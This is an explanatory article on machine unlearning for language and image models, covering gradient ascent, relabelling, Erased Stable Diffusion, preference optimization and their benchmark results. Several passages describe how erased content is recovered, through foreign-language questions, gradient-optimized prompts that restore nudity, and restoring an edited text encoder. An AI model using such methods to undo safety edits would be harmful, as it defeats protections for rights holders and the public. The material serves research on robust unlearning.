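# Comparing four categories of unlearning for generative models: fine-tuning, preference optimization, locate-then-edit and input control

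## What unlearning removes, and the four ways to do it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or the inputs that reach it, so that a chosen target no longer appears in its outputs while its other behaviour stays the same. The target may be as small as one passage or photograph, or as broad as an artist's style or the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most of the early work was a response to European data protection law, which gives people a right to demand erasure of their personal data. A company cannot easily honour that right once a model has trained on the data. Generative models, which produce text or images instead of sorting inputs into classes, added new reasons for unlearning. Authors and artists have sued their makers over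 copyright, and developers want to release models that give no help with weapons.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find one training example among a model's parameters and remove it. Deleting a record from a database is easy because the record is stored in one place, but a model doesn't store a training example that way.

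### How a language model and an image model produce their outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling step picks one, adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (billions of numbers that fix every calculation), so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, which *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives for a text $z$ of $|z|$ tokens as

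$$l(z) = -\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{i=2}^{|z|}\log \Pi(z_i \mid z_{<i})$$

where $\Pi(z_i \mid z_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ after everything before it. A loss close to zero means that each token was almost certain given the earlier ones, and in that case the model can recite the passage.

Recitation is the simpler case. Most of what a model retains from training is generalized from patterns across many texts, and it can express one piece of information in many ways. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model trained on bank data that outputs a sentence stating a named customer's income. A direct question can elicit that sentence, but so can "tell me the income of someone you know", and the customer wants neither prompt to work.

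To train a text-to-image diffusion model, developers add varying amounts of random noise to pictures, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, an openly released model used in many unlearning experiments, follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). That design runs these steps on a compressed version of the picture, which saves computation, and brings in the prompt through cross-attention layers.

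Cross-attention connects words to their appearance. A text encoder first turns each token of the prompt into a vector $c$. Two matrices in the layer then turn this vector into a key and a value, $k = W_k c$ and $v = W_v c$, while each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query $q$. The match between query and key sets how much of a word's value flows into that region:

$$\text{output} \propto \mathrm{softmax}(q k^{T})\, v$$

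If the prompt contains "Van Gogh", the value vectors computed from the name add to the image whatever the model learned to associate with it during training. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) therefore edits the two cross-attention matrices that compute keys and values from the prompt.

However, not all visual information passes through cross-attention. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, compared the layers of Stable Diffusion while it drew two similar cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributed to the car either way. An edit to cross-attention can therefore break the link between a name and the appearance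 it refers to but leave that appearance in the network.

One more piece of machinery matters for unlearning. At each step the model usually predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$. A minus sign in front of the bracket moves the picture away from the prompt, and some unlearning methods use this reversal. Some newer image models are autoregressive, meaning they build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), edits to matrices like $W_k$ and $W_v$ carry over to any architecture that has them, while methods that depend on the denoising schedule do not.

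### The model that never saw the data

An unlearning method usually works from two sets of examples. The forget set shows what to remove, and the retain set represents the other behaviour that the method tries to preserve.

In the classical setting both are parts of the training data. Write $D$ for the training data and $F$ for the forget set. The ideal result is the model that comes from training again from scratch on $D$ without $F$, since data that never entered training cannot have shaped the parameters. Training involves chance, and two runs on the same data with different random seeds end in different weights, so the formal definition compares probabilities. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues quote, an unlearning procedure $U$ succeeds if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

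$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), F, D) \in R] + \delta$$

and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. $A$ is the training procedure. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer could hardly tell the unlearned model from a retrained one.

For generative models, Liu and colleagues extend the forget set to include any undesired output paired with any prompt that might produce it. This set can include sentences that never appeared in the training data, in which case "training without it" is no longer a well-defined experiment.

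The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, first version July 2025) gives three reasons why retraining fails as a gold standard for generative models. Retraining costs too much, so in practice nobody has a retrained model to compare against. Generative outputs are random and open-ended, so parameters close to those of a retrained model are neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the target out of the outputs. The target can also survive in paraphrases, associations and related material after every exact copy is gone.

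The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of its training data and used 150,000 GPU-hours to train it, but the model can still generate nudity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* compared it with the older version 1.4 on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Some of the 417 may result from explicit images the filter missed, so the comparison does not separate poor filtering from generalization.

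CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, is a stronger example. Its training set held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and Bogen and colleagues show that the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable Mickey. Someone could remove those photographs too, but would then have to decide where to stop. For Spiderman, the paper's other example, thorough removal might take out comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

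The cost objection would weaken if training became cheap, but the other two would still stand. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless make a strong argument for retraining as the standard. Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must now undo this. If the developer only tests whether the model still answers the questions in that dataset, a model that refuses them will pass, even though it keeps the general skill that the traces helped to build. Comparing it with a model that never trained on the traces would show how much of the skill came from them. The disagreement arises partly because Feng and colleagues ask whether a model still outputs a target, while Yoon and colleagues ask whether certain data still influence the model. Retraining is the right standard only for the second question.

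### A sample, or everything it stands for

Feng and colleagues divide unlearning requests by the extent of the target. Point-wise unlearning lowers the probability that the model generates particular data points, such as one memorized paragraph or one person's record. Concept-wise unlearning tries to keep a concept out of the output for any input. Concept-wise requests are harder to specify because concepts have no agreed boundaries. Yoon and colleagues give the example of "forget Stephen King", which could refer to the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Choosing among these is a policy decision that can't be left to an algorithm.

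Triantafillou and colleagues make a different distinction, using "untraining" to mean undoing the effect of given examples and "unlearning" to mean removing the whole pattern that the examples represent. In their illustration, the training set consists of simple shapes, and the original model predicts all of them correctly. The forget set contains two circles and one star.

The goal of untraining is the model that would have come from training on the remaining shapes alone. That model still gets the two forgotten circles right, because several other circles remain in the data, but it gets the forgotten star wrong, because fewer stars remain. In unlearning, the three forgotten shapes are samples of a behaviour, "being a circle or a star". The ideal unlearned model gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, and everything else right.

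Untraining aims to match a model trained on $D \setminus F$, while unlearning aims to match one trained on $D \setminus F^{\text{full}}$, where $F^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept. The person making the request may never have seen most of these examples. The two goals are the same if the forget set $F$ already contains all of them. The goals differ most if $F$ holds only ordinary examples that the model never memorized, because correct untraining then changes nothing, while unlearning still requires a large change.

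Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which algorithms built for untraining worked when the forget set contained all the corrupted examples but failed badly when it contained only some. A method with a good record on deletion requests under privacy law, which are untraining problems, may therefore do poorly at unlearning problems, such as using a handful of samples to remove hazardous knowledge or an artistic style.

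Point-wise and concept-wise unlearning correspond only roughly to untraining and unlearning. Point-wise unlearning in the survey's sense tries to stop the model from producing a sample, whereas a perfectly untrained model may still produce it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a telephone number. A model retrained without any document that contains the number might still generate it, because the model has learned what telephone numbers look like. Papers also use the terms differently. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. In the wider literature "unlearning" covers both, so a reader has to find out which reference model, if any, a paper uses.

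### Suppression and removal

Unlearning can also aim at either suppression, which keeps the target out of the model's outputs, or removal, which means that the model no longer holds the information. Bogen and colleagues observe that most unlearning methods for generative AI aim at suppression, and that neither goal guarantees the other. A model can still produce something resembling the telephone number or Mickey Mouse after that data has been removed. Conversely, a model can stop outputting information that its weights still encode.

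*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes that opposite case using information theory. It splits a language model into a backbone, which builds internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into output. If unlearning makes the decoder insensitive to the target, the output carries very little information about the target. The amount left in the hidden representations depends only on the backbone, so it stays above zero however the decoder changes.

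*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of unlearning: suppression of behaviour, weakening of the internal representation, and true forgetting. It classes most gradient-based methods as suppression and considers true forgetting in large language models an open problem. A company that runs a model behind its own interface may need only suppression, but one that publishes the weights has to account for people who can inspect and retrain them.

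### Six mechanisms and four update scopes

The first version of the survey by Feng and colleagues sorts unlearning methods by mechanism, using the same six headings for text, image, audio and multimodal models: fine-tuning, preference optimization, locate-then-edit, input control, task vectors and inference guidance. The survey's later version uses a different scheme, and Liu and colleagues use only two groups, but the six headings have the advantage of describing what an engineer does.

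Most of the methods in the survey's tables fall into the first four categories. Task-vector methods train a copy of the model towards the target, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model. Inference guidance adjusts the model's predictions during generation, for instance by shifting its token probabilities by an amount estimated from two smaller models.

Fine-tuning continues training with a loss that penalizes the target. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. Many later forms add a term to preserve the model's behavior on the retain set.

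Preference optimization trains the model to disfavor the target output. Some methods pair the target with a preferred alternative, such as a refusal like "I don't know". Others use the target only as a negative example and lower its probability relative to the original model.

Locate-then-edit methods find the neurons, layers or matrices tied to the target and change only those. They may use gradients or activation patterns for the search, and some make the edit in a single calculation with no training run.

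Input control changes or filters the prompt, its embedding (the vectors that encode it) or the context, without changing the model's weights. A classifier can catch prompts about the target before they reach the model, or an operator can remove passages about the target from the documents a system retrieves to help it answer.

Feng and colleagues record each method's mechanism and its update scope, which can be all parameters, some parameters, an added module, or none. An added module is a small component that developers train and attach while keeping the original weights fixed. A method's category does not determine its scope, as a few of the survey's entries show.

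| Category | A text method and its scope | An image method and its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Eldan and Russinovich: further training on substitute labels (all parameters) | ESD: training away from a named concept (some parameters) |
| Preference optimization | Opt-Out: negative examples, with a limit on how far the weights drift (all parameters) | DUO: pairs of synthesized images (added module) |
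| Locate-then-edit | MemFlex: gradients select the parameters to update (some parameters) | UCE: one calculation on the cross-attention matrices (some parameters) |
| Input control | ECO: a classifier for incoming prompts (added module) | Negative prompts (none) |

Stable Diffusion reportedly imitates the work of Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, and each category offers a different way to remove her style. ESD, the fine-tuning method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, uses a frozen copy of the model to predict the noise with and without the artist's name, and trains a second copy until the name steers its predictions away from the style. Preference optimization would use pairs of pictures of the same scene, one in McKernan's style and one in another, to train the model to favour the second. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes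 DUO, which applies preference optimization to unsafe images. The locate-then-edit method UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, rewrites the cross-attention matrices so that "Kelly McKernan" produces roughly the keys and values that "art" produced before. Input control can put the artist's name in the negative prompt, a second piece of text that the sampler steers away from. This requires no training, but anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave the negative prompt out.

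## Fine-tuning the model against what it should forget

To fine-tune a model against a target, an engineer first collects a forget set and usually a retain set, then chooses a forget loss, a quantity that falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the target. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, write the full objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

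where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The retain loss rises when behaviour on the retain set gets worse or drifts from the original. If the weight $\lambda$ is too low, training damages unrelated abilities, and if it is too high, the target survives. Training then proceeds in small steps, and the learning rate sets their size.

Deciding when to stop is harder than in ordinary training, where the loss eventually levels off, because some forget losses never do. Engineers therefore usually train for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data), or save several versions along the way and test them afterwards.

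### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss is the training loss with its sign reversed. For prompts $x$ and target answers $y$ in the forget set $F$, gradient ascent minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Training lowered the loss on these examples, so raising it again should roughly undo the training. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that the reversal is not a true inverse, because the effect of training depends on the path it took, and a few steps uphill do not retrace that path.

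There is also a problem in the loss itself, which a single token is enough to show. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a target token with logit $z$ and probability $p$,

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

so each step pushes the logit down in proportion to $1-p$. The push is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. In ordinary training the same factor acts as a brake, since the upward push fades as the model becomes certain of the right token. Reversing the sign puts the brake at the wrong end. The push is weakest while the model still recites the target and strongest once the target has almost gone.

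The logarithm of $p$ has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by lowering $p$. Cutting $p$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the loss as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.01, even though the token is already rare at 0.01. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the model can keep lowering $p$ either by reducing the target's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens.

Gradient ascent lowers the logit of the penalized token and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, give the example "Harry Potter's two best friends are", which their original model completed with "Ron" or "Hermione" almost every time. Penalizing "Ron" takes many steps to have any effect, and then the most likely answer becomes "Hermione". In their other example, the forget set contains the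 sentence "Hello. My name is Harry". Penalizing the last word affects how the model completes "my name is" more than what it knows about Harry Potter, and the model needs that phrase in many other contexts.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent alone on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. They first trained a model on all the biographies and then tried to make it forget 5% of the authors over ten epochs. The model's utility quickly dropped to zero. On the forgotten authors, its resemblance to a model retrained without them improved briefly and then fell, and the model began to produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. They attribute it to the constant strength of the updates, which can keep moving the model away from its starting point without slowing down. Their method, negative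 preference optimization, weakens the updates as the text to be forgotten becomes unlikely.

Collapse can also appear as repetition. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) describes a collapsed model's predictions as nearly constant and low in entropy, meaning that a few tokens hold most of the probability. If the next token hardly depends on the text before it, the model will keep producing those few tokens.

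Long training and large forget sets make collapse more likely. According to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), gradient ascent often works on small datasets if it is limited to a few epochs. Damage also accumulates over repeated removal requests, as it does over long training. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) applied a series of requests to Llama 3.1, an openly released language model. Under gradient ascent, the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 0.58 after the first request to 0.31 after the fifth. A company that receives deletion requests every month would have to test a series of them, because a trial with a single request cannot reveal accumulated damage.

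### Adding a retain term

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. A common alternative replaces the ordinary training loss with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

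Here $R$ is the retain set and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. Ordinary training on the retained text directly raises the probability of only the token that comes next, whereas the KL penalty keeps the whole next-token distribution close to the original model's.

Di Gennaro and colleagues compared their own method, MASC, with others on MUSE, a benchmark whose two forget sets come from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The scores below measure knowledge of the content, and a good method should score close to the retrained model.

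| Model | News: forget set | News: retain set | Books: forget set | Books: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.45 | 54.90 | 47.12 | 69.13 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 32.55 | 55.31 | 30.29 | 68.74 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 25.30 | 34.38 | 0 | 41.23 |
| MASC | 19.37 | 23.14 | 30.90 | 65.30 |

Gradient ascent scores zero on the forget sets, but the model has also lost everything else, which only the retain columns show. Gradient difference avoids total collapse but still loses more than a third of the knowledge it should retain on both datasets. It also scores zero on the books, well below a model that never trained on them.

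The retain term only partly solves the problem because the forget loss still has no lower limit. Training can keep reducing the total loss by lowering the target's probability, as long as the loss on the retain examples doesn't rise too much. The retain term also doesn't directly protect abilities that the retain set doesn't cover. In the Llama 3.1 experiment, the model trained with gradient difference kept a stable MMLU score, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.03 after the fourth request to 4.94 after the fifth.

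A learning rate that is too high can also cause catastrophic forgetting despite the retain term. *UNO* (2025) tried to remove the digit 1 from a small generator of handwritten digits. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, 49 updates caused catastrophic forgetting, both with gradient ascent alone and with ascent combined with descent on the other digits.

A retain term can also protect the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied fourteen unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama model. They measured how strongly each unlearned model still favoured the correct token over its closest competitor, at the point in each forgotten answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, this preference remained stronger than in a model trained only on the retain set. The exception was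 gradient difference on the largest model, where the preference fell below that level only because the model's general abilities had collapsed.

Yin and colleagues explain this by the overlap between the forget and retain sets. About 44% of the word pairs in TOFU's forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set, so training on the retained text makes some of the forgotten text more likely again. For losses whose gradient shrinks as the target becomes unlikely, they give an argument for why the retain term outweighs the forget term. For gradient difference they have to assume it, although their measurements fit the assumption. They propose a short further round of training in which the size of the update depends on the remaining gap to the retrained model. Its main drawback is lower utility on retained material.

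MASC deals with the stopping problem directly. At each position in a forgotten text, it compares the original next token with the model's most likely alternatives, and it penalizes the token only if it still dominates them. Training stops once few enough tokens in a small sample of the forget set remain dominant. If at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the $T$ tokens in a passage have probability $\rho$ or less, the probability of reciting the whole passage is at most

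$$\rho^{\lceil (1-\alpha)T \rceil}$$

For a passage of 100 tokens with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is $0.5^{90}$, less than one in $10^{27}$. It applies only to word-for-word recitation, so the model may still give the same information in a paraphrase. MASC came close to the retrained model on the books, but on the news articles it lost more than half of the retained knowledge. A stopping rule based on the forget set can't guarantee that the retain set is intact when training stops.

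### Training on substitute answers

Gradient ascent trains the model away from an unwanted answer without specifying what it should say instead. Relabelling supplies a replacement answer, which can be as plain as "I don't know", and trains the model towards it with an ordinary loss. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines the two by adding a loss on safe answers to gradient ascent, which partly steers the model towards those answers.

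Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment is the best-known early example of relabelling. They wanted Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to continue text from the books as if it had never read them. To do this, they needed a plausible substitute for every token, which they found by combining two methods.

First they trained a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" copy completes even a neutral phrase such as "His best friends were" with names from the series. A token whose logit rises in the reinforced copy is probably specific to the books. They also asked GPT-4 to list distinctive expressions in the text and suggest generic equivalents, which produced a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The original model then read the translated text and predicted each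 next token. The two sets of predictions give

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}})$$

where each $v$ lists the logits of all tokens, and ReLU keeps positive differences and sets negative ones to zero. The token with the highest resulting logit becomes the new label. Suppose that "Ron" has a logit of 10 in the translated reading and 11 in the reinforced copy, while "her" has 7 in both. With $\alpha = 5$, the value they used, "Ron" drops to 5 and "her" wins.

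Eldan and Russinovich then trained the model on the original text with these labels. The context still contained "Harry" and "Hermione", but the model learned to continue with a word that would suit any story. This breaks the link between the names and the magical world, which renaming Harry would not do. Using the dictionary alone could teach the model to write "Hi, my name is Jon" straight after a sentence that called the speaker Harry, so they left each name out of the loss after its first appearance in a block of text.

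After 120 training steps, a score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, had fallen from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability suffered little, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, falling from 0.577 to 0.557. Labels from the reinforced copy alone left the model able to answer basic questions about Harry's friends, and labels from the dictionary alone could match the low familiarity score only by reducing general ability more.

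However, these prompts were in English and mostly resembled the training text. Eldan and Russinovich themselves found that the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though it attributed the school to an invented "Harry Hex" series, and still supplied the insult "Mudblood". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) questioned a model in Russian after Harry Potter unlearning, and it correctly identified Harry, Dumbledore and Snape. A short, oddly worded English prompt also made it produce one of Dumbledore's lines from the books. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply to Eldan and Russinovich, calls the removal "harder than reported" in its subtitle.

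The Russian answers suggest that the method changed how the model continues English passages about Harry Potter but left much of the underlying knowledge in place, which is suppression rather than removal. The method may also suit fiction better than other targets. Eldan and Russinovich note that textbooks and other non-fiction have fewer invented names to replace and contain ideas that are hard to capture in a dictionary of substitutions.

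### Erased Stable Diffusion

In image models, the standard fine-tuning method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues designed to need only the name of the target, with no forget set of pictures. One copy of the model stays frozen while the other trains, and each step goes as follows:

1. The trainable copy partly denoises a picture from a prompt $c$ that names the target, such as "Van Gogh". The result is a noisy picture $x_t$.
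2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in $x_t$ twice, once with the prompt, $\epsilon^*(x_t, c, t)$, and once without it, $\epsilon^*(x_t, t)$. The difference between the two predictions is what the name adds.
3. The method subtracts this difference from the prediction without the prompt:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon^*(x_t, t)]$$

4. The trainable copy predicts the noise with the prompt, and its weights change to reduce the squared distance between its prediction and $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$.

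With $\eta = 0$ the model would learn to ignore the name, while with $\eta = 1$ it learns to move as far away from Van Gogh's style as the original moved towards it. The formula comes from reducing a picture's probability in proportion to $1/P(c \mid x)^\eta$, so that pictures the original model associates more strongly with $c$ are reduced more. Bayes' rule turns this goal into a difference between two gradients, which are then replaced by the noise predictions.

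ESD is more stable than gradient ascent because the frozen copy supplies a fixed, finite target. The squared distance cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the trainable copy approaches the target. A larger $\eta$ still does more damage because it puts the target further from anything the model would normally predict. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. Raising $\eta$ to 10 removed 92% but lowered accuracy by 34%.

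The choice of layers matters as much as $\eta$. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, and ESD-u trains the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, pictures in other artists' styles also lost some of that style, while ESD-x mostly confined the change to prompts that named him. They therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In a small study, 13 participants rated how likely a picture was to be by a given artist, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.21 for imitations by the original model and 1.12 after ESD-x.

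*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes the recommendation for removing nudity. Like ESD-x, its method trains only cross-attention, but it does not use ESD's negative-guidance target, and it reduced nudity much more. If that result holds generally, ESD-x's weakness on nudity comes at least partly from its training target, and changing the other layers may be an unnecessary risk.

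Whole object classes were harder to erase cleanly. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten classes one at a time and checked the generated images with a classifier. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasure was least effective for churches, which the classifier still recognized 54.2% of the time, because the model often removed only the crosses and left the buildings. Erasing "French horn" nearly eliminated the instrument but reduced recognition of the other classes to 49.4%.

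### Anchor concepts and adversarial training

*All but One* (2023) observes that ESD tends to replace the target with something completely unrelated, because it pushes the model away from Van Gogh, for example, without specifying a sensible replacement. Anchor-based erasure specifies one by training the model to make the same noise prediction for a prompt naming the target as for a prompt naming an anchor, usually a broader concept. "A field by Van Gogh" might then produce what "a painting of a field" produced before training. The calculation resembles relabelling in a language model, with the anchor's prediction as the substitute answer.

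The anchor makes the replacement more sensible, but *All but One* reports that the change still leaks to nearby concepts. Training on one name also leaves open what should happen to related ones. According to *CRCE* (2025), ESD has this limitation because it concentrates on the target and ignores related concepts, some of which should disappear with it while others should stay.

Weak erasure becomes more obvious when someone searches for prompts that bring the target back. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) tested nudity erasure with an attack that uses the edited model's gradients to optimize the prompt. Neither of the two erasure methods offered real protection against this attack, which succeeded in 79.7% of attempts on the unedited model, 76.1% after ESD and 86.6% after anchor-based erasure.

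Adversarial training makes this search part of unlearning. It alternates between finding a prompt that makes the partly edited model produce the target and training the model against that prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes two such methods, AdvUnlearn and Receler, which both build on ESD and add a penalty for changes on a set of retained concepts. They need the penalty because training against many hostile prompts can damage more than the target concept. AdvUnlearn resisted attacks best when it changed the text encoder instead of the network that predicts noise. Editing the encoder is efficient because every prompt passes through it, but it is a separate component, so anyone with the model's files could restore the original.

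In the comparison by Mansi and colleagues, AdvUnlearn cut the attack's success rate to 21.1%, but it produced nudity on 26% of prompts from a standard benchmark, compared with 17.9% for the unedited model. An erasure method should not increase nudity on ordinary test prompts, so AdvUnlearn's figures need independent confirmation.

### Choosing the weights again at every step

ESD trains whole groups of layers, although only some of their weights may matter for a given target. Selective fine-tuning trains only the weights most strongly connected to the target. An earlier method, SalUn, chooses these weights once, before training. Mansi and colleagues found that the set of relevant weights changes after every update, so a choice made at the start soon becomes outdated.

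TRuST chooses which weights to update anew at each training step. The model generates a picture of the target, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, rates it. TRuST then calculates how much a small change in each cross-attention weight would alter the score. It updates only the weights whose influence exceeds the average by more than two standard deviations. One version of its loss penalizes the number of influential weights, and the other reduces how strongly the noise prediction depends on them. Both add a term that preserves performance on a retain set. TRuST resembles locate-then-edit methods in searching for relevant weights, but it repeats the search throughout training.

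The version that penalizes the number of influential weights reduced the attack's success rate to 1.2% after 100 training steps, compared with 1,000 steps for ESD. Mansi and colleagues also built a version of SalUn that repeats its selection of weights at every step. It did less damage to other concepts than the original SalUn and needed fewer training steps (900 compared with 1,300), but took six hours instead of two. TRuST did less damage than either and finished in under an hour. Repeating the selection therefore explains part of TRuST's advantage over the original SalUn, and using CLIP to make the selection appears to explain much of the rest.

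Switching off the selected weights without any training did not work. When Mansi and colleagues disabled the 23 weights selected for Van Gogh, his style disappeared, but unrelated pictures got worse. When they disabled the 14 selected for "dog", the model could still draw dogs. The information was spread beyond the selected weights, and some of those weights also served other concepts.

The retain term is still needed even with such narrow updates. Without it, erasing "dog" also damaged "cat", but not mountains or rocks. Even with the term, erasing Van Gogh's style made the model somewhat worse at drawing the other things that a prompt asked for, lowering the score for those from 0.933 to 0.817. Mansi and colleagues traced the loss to roses, other flowers and trees, which they associate with his paintings.

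## Preference optimization: training the model to disfavour an output

Preference optimization lowers the target output's probability only relative to a preferred answer or to the original model, and the training updates get smaller as that difference grows, whereas gradient ascent lowers the probability without limit.

### Direct preference optimization and "I don't know"

Developers mostly use preference optimization to make chat models more helpful. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to favour the kind they chose. When developers use it for unlearning, they don't need human judges, because they always treat the answer in the forget set as the rejected one.

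The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, set out the reasoning behind it. Suppose that every answer has a reward $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The model should earn as much reward as it can, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model under these terms satisfies

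$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels in the difference. DPO can therefore use the model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

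Training can reduce this loss by raising the preferred answer, lowering the rejected one, or both.

To make a model unlearn one of the TOFU biographies, an engineer can train it with the true answer as the rejected response and "I don't know" as the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also said "I don't know" to common-sense questions, which they call excessive ignorance. A likely reason is that the same short reply is preferred in every pair, so the model can widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses in all of them by making that reply more likely everywhere. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) adds that the stock reply is very different from the model's original answers, so learning it takes larger changes to the weights.

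### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids the choice of a preferred answer by dropping that term from the DPO loss. With a factor of 2 in front, what remains is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

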